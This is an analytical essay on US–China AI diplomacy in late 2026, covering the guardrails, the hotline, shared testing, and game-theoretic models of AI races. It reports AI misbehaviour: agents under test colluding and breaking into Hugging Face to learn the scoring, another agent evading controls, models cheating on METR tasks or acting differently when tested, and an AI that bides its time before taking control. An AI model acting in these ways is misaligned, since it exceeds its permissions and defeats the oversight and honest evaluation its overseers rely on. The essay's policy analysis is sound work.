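The Washington summit produced an American–Chinese dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) interpreted this as the leaders' next meeting, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China.

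They met there on 19 November, for the third time that year. Several people then gave differing accounts of what the two sides had agreed or wanted on AI.

| Who | Where | What he reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 19 November | Interview with NBC | Both sides thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" |
| Trump, 20 November | White House briefing | He and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" |
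| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 20 November | Interview with CNBC | People should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Xi, 19 November | Account by the state news agency Xinhua | The two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The best-known phrase, "minimum guardrails", has the weakest source, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's article that may have translated Trump's words back into English. The article also quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi had not gone into what "minimum" meant. His remarks the next day are better documented but no more specific. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, no details followed about what the guardrails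 would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The official Chinese version is more reserved. In Xinhua's account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI, which falls short of announcing an agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI and drug control. Neither the call nor the pledge would require developers in either country to do anything.

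The meaning of "super intelligence" is unsettled. Trump uses it for AI in general, and the White House said in September that Xi had agreed to the term. Researchers use it for AI far beyond human ability, so guardrails for "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot or only systems that don't exist yet. A limit can't become a focal point for the two governments while they may be thinking of different things.

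### A limit on military use, in two versions

Bessent's account comes closest to a red line. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him in two versions, one requiring people to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and the other barring AI from acting on its own in "major military actions". A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule but not the second.

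VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so those statements can't settle which version the presidents meant. One of them was the fact sheet published on 20 November in The White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026).

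Because the rule limits use, it avoids the problem of the unknown threshold. It extends a 2024 agreement between the two countries that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. It also requires little of either country. Bessent said that competition between American and Chinese AI would continue unaffected, and he described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

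Keeping to it would be harder than announcing it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He said that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who has five seconds to approve a strike that a program recommends is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The other side can see the strike but not whether anyone thought about it. Each army would gain by reducing the person's role to a formality, whatever the other did, and would have little chance of being caught.

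### Guardrails and chip controls in the same week

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. China objected and threatened countermeasures. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, and Bessent said they were ordering few while building up their own industry.

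Each restriction that Washington imposes now leaves less to withhold later from a country that breaks an agreement, and China would have even less to lose if it made its own chips. Trump said at his briefing that the Chinese would make chips if America did not sell them. The controls may still protect the American lead, as McGuire hopes.

Trump did not present the guardrails as a change of mind about rules. In Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. KJZZ noted that Trump was facing growing technology outages at home at the time and had replaced the White House's cyber director. A president who opposed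 all limits in principle would not have needed to mention guardrails, so Shenzhen is some evidence that the idea has become politically useful in Washington, but it is not yet evidence that either government would give anything up.

### The deadline at the end of 2026

Governments will not meet the Global Call's deadline for working, enforced red lines. The closest thing to a red line that the two leading AI powers have discussed is an unwritten rule about military decisions, which exists in two versions and which no one can check. On AI that replicates itself, helps to make biological weapons or escapes human control, Shenzhen produced an undefined term, and the Paris Call set no shared limits.

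Trump's plan for joint guardrails could lead to the treaty talks that the organisers suggested as a first step, but he gave no date. The rest of the trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

Pressure for a firmer limit is growing inside the United States. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could hardly expect to stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and that researchers would have to depart from the default path. Two months earlier, Meta's chief executive had seen no need for the industry to slow down. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which she said could not wait until 2027.

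## Whether shared testing can narrow the uncertainty enough

Wang and Ansari called for restraint without saying how capable AI must become to be dangerous, because nobody knows. Better testing might reduce that uncertainty, and it is one of the few kinds of joint AI work that both American and Chinese officials have endorsed.

Tests might show how capable each rival's systems are, or at what capability danger begins. Current tests mostly measure capability, which helps a government check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. But if the climate experiments are a guide, knowing where danger begins matters more for whether rivals want to keep one.

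### Measuring a model and measuring a danger

In a typical capability test, a tester gives a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and records whether it succeeds. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. But a test of the model alone can't show whether that ability would cause a catastrophe, because that also depends on how many real networks have the same weakness, how fast defenders fix it, and who is using the model.

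In December 2026, American officials and the companies behind the White House accord reaffirmed the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography, the science of secret codes, were not yet an immediate and widespread threat, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The discoveries were evidence of what AI could do, but the threat they posed also depended on conditions outside the AI systems, which another government could reasonably judge differently.

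Nobody can run a trial that ends in catastrophe, so evidence about the danger threshold has to be indirect. It can come from people attempting harmless versions of a dangerous task with a model's help, or from near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in. Developers who pass a level of capability without harm also learn that the threshold lies above that level, but any such step could cause the catastrophe.

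### Who tests whose models

Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, founded the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. In its joint exercises, several institutes test the same model with the same questions, each using its own staff and computers, then compare scores and look for the causes of any differences. Their first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and covered general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The institutes found that seemingly minor differences in method, and in how each hosted the model, could change the results. Later exercises included AI agents. This work is necessary before rivals can rely on each other's results, but China is not a member.

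The UK's AI Security Institute also tests companies' models before release, with the companies' consent. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 together. o1 solved 45 percent of the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. It solved 36 percent of the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, compared with 46 percent for the best comparison model. If each institute had relied only on its own challenges, they would have disagreed about whether o1 was an advance in hacking ability.

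The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit would see more, because they would work inside the companies and could examine models before outsiders know they exist. This could shorten the time a model stays hidden, which should make it easier for rivals to keep to a slower pace. But rivals would not see everything the evaluators see, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed. The White House accord has a similar limit. Mediafax reports that an independent committee of each company's board must meet by 31 January 2027 to review the company's compliance. Other companies and governments may therefore learn only what the company publishes.

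According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI. Their request suggests that they don't think existing tools are good enough.

The first sign that Washington and Beijing might cooperate on testing came on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue, which the Shenzhen meeting would advance, should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

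Exchanging practices involves much less than joint testing, since each side would learn how the other tests its models but not the results. The United States would also struggle to share its most relevant methods, because the benchmarks it uses to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities are classified. It is unclear whether the exchange has begun. The Straits Times reported that the AI agreement Bessent emphasised ten days later, after the Shenzhen meeting, concerned military decisions. Trump and Xi also left their minimum guardrails undefined, and governments can't compare test results until they agree on what they are testing for.

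China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released on 14 September, supports international cooperation on evaluation methods. In his Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, Bharath Reddy thinks common methods could help the US and China agree on a threshold for hacking ability, on how to test the sealed environments meant to contain AI agents, and on which incidents to report. That would be useful, but the agreed threshold might not be the point where danger begins. Common tests would show whether a model had crossed the threshold, but the two governments would still have to use judgement to choose it.

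Open models already allow a kind of shared testing that needs no agreement, because anyone can download and examine them. Several leading Chinese models are open, so American testers can study them in detail, while Chinese testers can reach the best American models only through the companies' own services, if at all. The Indian Express reports that Chinese officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict overseas access to advanced models. Restrictions would make misuse harder but would also remove one of the few ways either country can learn about the other's progress.

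### When the answer depends on the scoring

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheated tasks as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Another way of scoring them gave 71 hours.

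The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but a government worried about models breaking rules to reach a goal has good reason to care what a model achieves by cheating. Two rivals could each choose the scoring that suits them, so a treaty limit of 100 hours would forbid GPT-5.6 Sol under one method and allow it under another.

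The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, that is 18 months of progress. McGuire estimated the American lead over China at eight months, so an error of this size could hide which country was ahead.

METR also has few tasks long enough to measure the best models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose one model can do half of all such tasks and another can do 80 percent. On five tasks, the weaker model would have a 19 percent chance of passing at least four, and the stronger one would have a 26 percent chance of passing three or fewer. Telling them apart with about a 5 percent chance of error either way would take around 25 tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make, because someone has to find out how long skilled people take to finish them, and models may have improved again by the time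 the tasks are ready.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score is not proof of low ability.

Better funding would reduce some of these errors. More long tasks would make the estimates more stable, and testers could agree in advance on how to score cheating. Even then, they would not know how long a time horizon is dangerous.

### What rivals do when they can see each other

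Even if testers solved these problems and every developer knew exactly how advanced the others were, the race might not be safer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) found that sharing information could make things worse. In its model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

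If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Lowering safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

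| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts back on safety if the runner-up is close, which is common. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak. Secrecy is therefore safer in most of the table. The fourth row is an exception because teams that care less about beating each other need a smaller lead before they act safely.

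Armstrong and colleagues' model is a weak argument against shared testing today. Its safest case requires teams to know nothing about their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, but it doesn't describe companies that test their models all the time. Teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, so no team can use what it learns to reward a rival's restraint. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements need. Fudenberg and Koh mention that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also studied how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

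The model does capture the danger that arises when competitors can see that they are nearly tied. In the experiment, participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, which suggests that real people may respond to such information in a similar way. A test that shows a government only that its rival is slightly ahead could therefore do more harm than no test.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, faster news that a rival has stopped can help or hurt, depending on how much the companies trust each other. In one numerical example, racing carries a constant hazard of 1 per unit of time. With a year as the unit, that is a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year. When each company is certain that the other is rational, endless racing is not an equilibrium if news that a rival has stopped takes less than 15 years on average to arrive. In a second case, each company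 thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival is a fanatic who will never stop.

| Average time before a company learns that its rival has stopped | What two rational companies do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Both race until disaster |
| 6 months | They can stop, but the chance that both race until disaster could be as high as 90% |
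| No delay | They can stop, but that chance could still be as high as 30% |

Cutting the delay from three years to one therefore makes a previously avoidable disaster certain. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if the delay falls below seven months. If companies thought the chance that a rival was rational was below about 5 percent, even instant detection would not be enough. If they thought it was 33 percent, instant detection would keep the chance of endless racing to at most 1 percent.

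Fudenberg and Koh chose these numbers to illustrate an extremely dangerous race. Still, the example is a reason to be careful about partial transparency between governments that distrust each other. Evaluators who publish their findings once a year might be no better than having no evaluators, and possibly worse, while evaluators who could confirm a halt within weeks might make a halt possible. The example also suggests that shared testing could be more valuable for the trust it builds among the testers than for its scores.

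Learning that AI is more dangerous may not slow a race either. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the danger from existing models continues after development stops. A company then stops when

growth in its profits ≤ growth in the hazard / (discount rate + current hazard)

Suppose another year of development would raise a company's profits by 30 percent and the yearly hazard by 5 percentage points, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The company stops if the profit gain is smaller than the added hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. If the current hazard is 5 percent, that ratio is 0.05/0.15, or 33 percent, and the company stops. If joint tests convince it that the current hazard is 10 percent, the ratio falls to 25 percent and the company continues, because its expected future profits are smaller and it has less to lose from adding to the danger.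 Tests that showed the danger growing faster would have the opposite effect. For testers who want to encourage restraint, showing how much risk the next model would add may therefore matter more than showing how risky the present one is.

In all these models, the players already know how the risk depends on their actions. The results therefore cover what happens when rivals learn more about each other, but not tests that would show where danger begins.

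### How far the range would have to shrink

Barrett and Dannenberg's game gives a rough idea of how far such tests would have to narrow the uncertainty. Cooperation in the game was possible only if the range of possible thresholds was no more than 15.8 chips wide. If the range started at 100 chips and each research success halved it, three successes would be needed. The table compares the value of one additional expensive chip to its buyer after each success with the chip's net cost of €0.95.

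| Width of range (chips) | Worth of one more chip to its buyer | Does buying it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €0.15 | No |
| 50 | €0.30 | No |
| 25 | €0.60 | No |
| 12.5 | €1.20 | Yes, if the others do their part |

The first two successes remove three-quarters of the uncertainty but do not change what a selfish player would do. This fits the experiments, in which groups with a range of 30 chips failed just as those with a range of 100 did. A government that paid for the first two rounds of research and saw no change in its rivals might give up just before the round that would have worked.

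The AI race may need far more precision. If the prize for winning raises the gain from going ahead elevenfold, as in Gan's model, the dividing line falls to about 1.4 chips, and reaching it would take seven halvings of the range. Developers could not safely learn this much by experience. Even to narrow a 100-chip range to 15.8 chips by advancing without harm, they would have to pass 84 percent of the possible thresholds, with an 84 percent chance of catastrophe. The narrowing would have to come mainly from indirect evidence, the kind that current tests provide least.

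Errors in measuring capability make the problem harder, because a developer has to know how capable its AI is as well as where the threshold lies. If Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips but could count the pot only to within 8 chips either way, they would be as uncertain as if the threshold could lie anywhere in a 16-chip range. That range is just wide enough that cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

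Smaller errors also matter. If the range is 10 chips wide and the count can be off by 3 either way, the combined uncertainty spans 16 chips, with the extremes much less likely than the middle. Selfish players would stop buying chips when the next one would reduce the risk too little to be worth it, leaving a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. With a perfect count, they could have removed the risk entirely. Better capability tests would therefore help to reduce the danger if scientists had already narrowed down where it begins, but would do little if the range were as wide as the one AI developers probably face.

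Changing the payoffs also moves the dividing line, so tests don't have to narrow the range enough on their own. With a range of 25 chips, players could cooperate if the loss rose from €15 to €23.75, or if the net cost of a chip fell from €0.95 to €0.60. Either change would have the same effect as halving the range a third time. For AI, a penalty for going ahead or an agreement to share the gains could have a similar effect. A penalty would still depend on shared tests, since both sides would need to agree on whether a developer had crossed the limit. But those tests would only need to measure capability reliably, which testers are much closer to doing than measuring where danger begins.

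## Whether warning signs will come in time and be acted on

Even if tests cannot locate the danger threshold in advance, developers may get signs that they are close to it. To stop a race, a warning has to show precisely where the danger begins, convince every rival and come early enough for them to respond. These requirements conflict because, as Hurlstone and colleagues point out, the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop.

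### Warnings in the laboratory

In 2025, Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning halfway through a climate game could rescue cooperation. They had 240 people from the University of Western Australia play the ten-round game that Dannenberg and colleagues had used, in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. As in the earlier game, groups that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of what they had left.

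Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Ten groups played each version.

| What the group knew | Average total | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
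| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The wide warning had no clear effect. Groups that received it gave slightly more but had a slightly lower chance of avoiding catastrophe, because the warning ruled out the low thresholds they would have met anyway. The narrow warning raised contributions sharply in the second half of the game, but the improvement from 42 to 61 percent was not statistically significant, and with ten groups in each version it could be luck.

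Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning gave the $132 needed to be safe, which came to $22 per player, just $2 more than a fair share of $120. Self-interest explains why the others stopped short. Once a group has given about $125, a typical player has $19 left and would lose $17 of it in a catastrophe. Giving another dollar lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 24, which is worth 72 cents to that player, while keeping the dollar is worth 74 cents, given the chance of losing most of it. Selfish players would therefore stop there and accept a 29 percent chance of catastrophe.

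### When the danger turns out to be closer

A warning may also reveal that the threshold is nearer than everyone thought. In the 2026 manuscript *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this online with 750 people in groups of five, assigning 25 groups to each of six versions of the experiment. The rules were almost the same, with 40 tokens each instead of dollars. In two versions, the groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was much higher, so they had to give more to stay safe.

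| What the group knew | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 100 | 100% | Not compared |
| 50 to 150 throughout | 80% | Not compared |
| Threshold of 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 throughout | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 90% | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

The reported 90 percent cannot be exact for 25 groups, and the manuscript's significance test is consistent with 24 of them, or 96 percent. The sharper warning may have helped groups reach the first threshold. All 25 groups that got it did so, compared with 20 of the 25 that got no warning, a difference on the border of statistical significance. At the nearer threshold, neither warning made a significant difference compared with groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start.

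One reason is that the warning came late. Groups gave roughly 60 tokens in the first half, so they needed another 90 to reach 150, and the rules allowed them at most 100 in the second half. Almost everyone then had to give the maximum in almost every round.

Cooperating also required more trust when the threshold was nearer. Suppose the group cannot succeed without a player's fair share. A player who gives nothing will end up with 4 of their 40 tokens. With a threshold of 100, the fair share is 20, and a player who gives it keeps 20 tokens if the group succeeds and 2 if it fails, so giving is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 11 percent. With a threshold of 150, the fair share is 30, and the player keeps 10 or 1, so the chance of success must be above 33 percent. This may be why more than a third of groups failed even when they knew from the beginning that the threshold was 150.

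AI developers who learned that danger was closer than they had thought would have less time to change course and would have to give up more of what they had planned to build. One finding that could help them is that players' pledges after the halfway point predicted what they gave, while their pledges at the start did not. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore suggest requiring countries to make new commitments when they receive a precise warning.

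Neither experiment tested whether rivals would believe a warning. The warnings came from the experimenters, were always true, and reached everyone in a group at the same moment, so nobody had reason to suspect that another player had invented them to gain an advantage.

### Whether there will be an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign of approaching danger would get people to act together. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

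Yudkowsky argues that people look to others to decide whether to worry, while trying to seem calm themselves. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows it's acceptable to leave. He expected no equivalent alarm for AI, because important advances often look distant even to the people about to make them. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

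This argument is stronger for rivals than for a single developer. A government gains little by stopping if only it is alarmed, so it needs to know that its rival is alarmed too.

Others expect smaller disasters to come first and to be impossible to ignore. If small AI disasters are 100 times as common as catastrophic ones, the chance that the first disaster is a catastrophe is 1 in 101. But if governments act only after fifty small disasters, the chance that a catastrophe happens first rises to 39 percent. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects something like this in military AI, with fatal mistakes recurring "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", according to VOA. In November, Yassamin Ansari shared Alexandr Wang's essay and asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed.

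Some evidence suggests that a smaller danger can prepare people for a larger one. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a climate game by Milinski's group in which players had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game. This made groups modestly more likely to reach the final target. But small disasters are a useful guide only if they have the same causes as large ones. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would give people no smaller danger to learn from.

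### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability is the best test so far of how people respond to a warning. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

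The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. The warning therefore reached the victim before the developer. It showed that the agents could break into a well-known company and would exceed their instructions, but not how much more capable such agents could become before a similar incident became uncontrollable.

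The Tribune reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI said the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. The leaders who signed the Call for Control also cited the incident, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Bharath Reddy blamed poor test design. President Trump, who had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, wrote before his September summit with Xi that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

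Asked about executives who fear losing control of their models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He also said that the administration could intervene if a laboratory went ahead despite safety concerns, but that government reviews of models were voluntary. This leaves the decision to slow down with companies, each of which fears losing ground if it does so alone.

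Bessent thought a different incident had alarmed Beijing. He said Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this made Chinese officials realise how powerful the technology was. This is only an American official's account of Chinese thinking, but it's plausible that governments pay most attention to incidents that harm them. Rivals may therefore be alarmed by different incidents.

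Positions shifted over the following months. In November, Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" when he announced joint guardrails with Xi, KJZZ reports. By December, the signatories of the White House accord were planning controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). That wording closely fits the July break-in at Hugging Face. But Amodei had since called for a slower pace, and the United States had gone through a series of technology outages, so it is hard to say how much of the change the break-in caused. The new controls are meant to contain models and would not limit how capable they become.

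A frightening demonstration can also make the technology more attractive. If a government concludes after a break-in that both the loss from a catastrophe and the gain from going ahead are twice as large as it had thought, Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line does not move, and cooperation is no easier than before.

### A hotline without agreed triggers

A channel between governments could help with one of these problems, that neither side knows what the other has seen. christian.r (2024) argued for one in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* two years before the governments agreed to it. Bessent made the immediate proposal, discussing a "notification mechanism" with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. He said the two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

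Both governments announced the agreement at the end of Xi's visit that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, each of which gives the channel one sentence. The United States promises a channel for "SI incidents" and China promises one for "AI incidents". Neither text defines an incident or specifies what each side must report.

If governments have not agreed on which incidents to report, the absence of a report is weak evidence that nothing happened. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of a serious incident in the other country. If both governments have listed the incidents they must report, and always report them, a year without a report means there were none. If they report only half, a year without a report lowers the chance that one happened from 10 percent to about 5. Governments also have reasons not to report, since doing so reveals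 a failure and perhaps a new ability. A clear duty to report would at least make staying silent a violation that the other side could later discover.

A call saying that an AI intrusion was an accident may also be hard to believe. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The call would be more convincing if it came before the victim noticed, or if the caller shared the agents' records and helped to shut them down. OpenAI could not have given such early notice in July because it didn't yet know that its agents were involved.

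The same article quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash) and who would answer at each end. Those questions were still open when the presidents met in Shenzhen. A few days earlier, VOA (2026) cited a Reuters report that the mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides had communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials. After the meeting, it was still unclear whether the channel had opened.

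### False alarms and alarms that people explain away

Agreed triggers would bring false alarms. Suppose that real danger is close in one year out of fifty, and that an alarm goes off in 90 percent of those years and in 10 percent of the others. Only about 16 percent of alarms would then be real. Responding to all of them could still be worthwhile. If a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as a pause, and a pause would prevent it, then pausing at every alarm would prevent about 16 times as much harm as it caused, on average. But a government that had paused for five false alarms would struggle to persuade its public, or its rival, to pause again.

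Rivals may also suspect that a warning is self-serving, as when Global Times questioned Amodei's motives. Evidence that both sides can examine is less open to this suspicion than a statement by one side's company, so there is good reason to tie triggers to visible acts or shared tests.

People can ignore real warning signs because they find a specific cause for each one. A badly designed test environment did contribute to the July break-in, and fixing it was sensible. But every incident has some immediate cause, so people can always conclude that fixing it solved the problem. A better test is whether similar incidents continue after the fix. An OpenAI agent got past another set of controls that September, which makes it harder to blame the July break-in on a single mistake.

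People find it harder to explain away a warning if they have said beforehand what would worry them. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years, and at first nobody answered. Governments could ask their own experts a similar question, and write down which events would change their minds, before the next incident gives anyone a reason to shift the standard.

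They would also need to decide what to do next. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* argues that early warning in the Arctic is "inert without an action space", meaning a set of responses that people have designed and tested in advance. For AI, the first response could be small, such as a two-week suspension of the kind of test that went wrong while the other side examines the records. In the example above, about five in six of those suspensions would be unnecessary, but each would be far less disruptive than an open-ended halt, so rivals would have less reason to ignore the next alarm.
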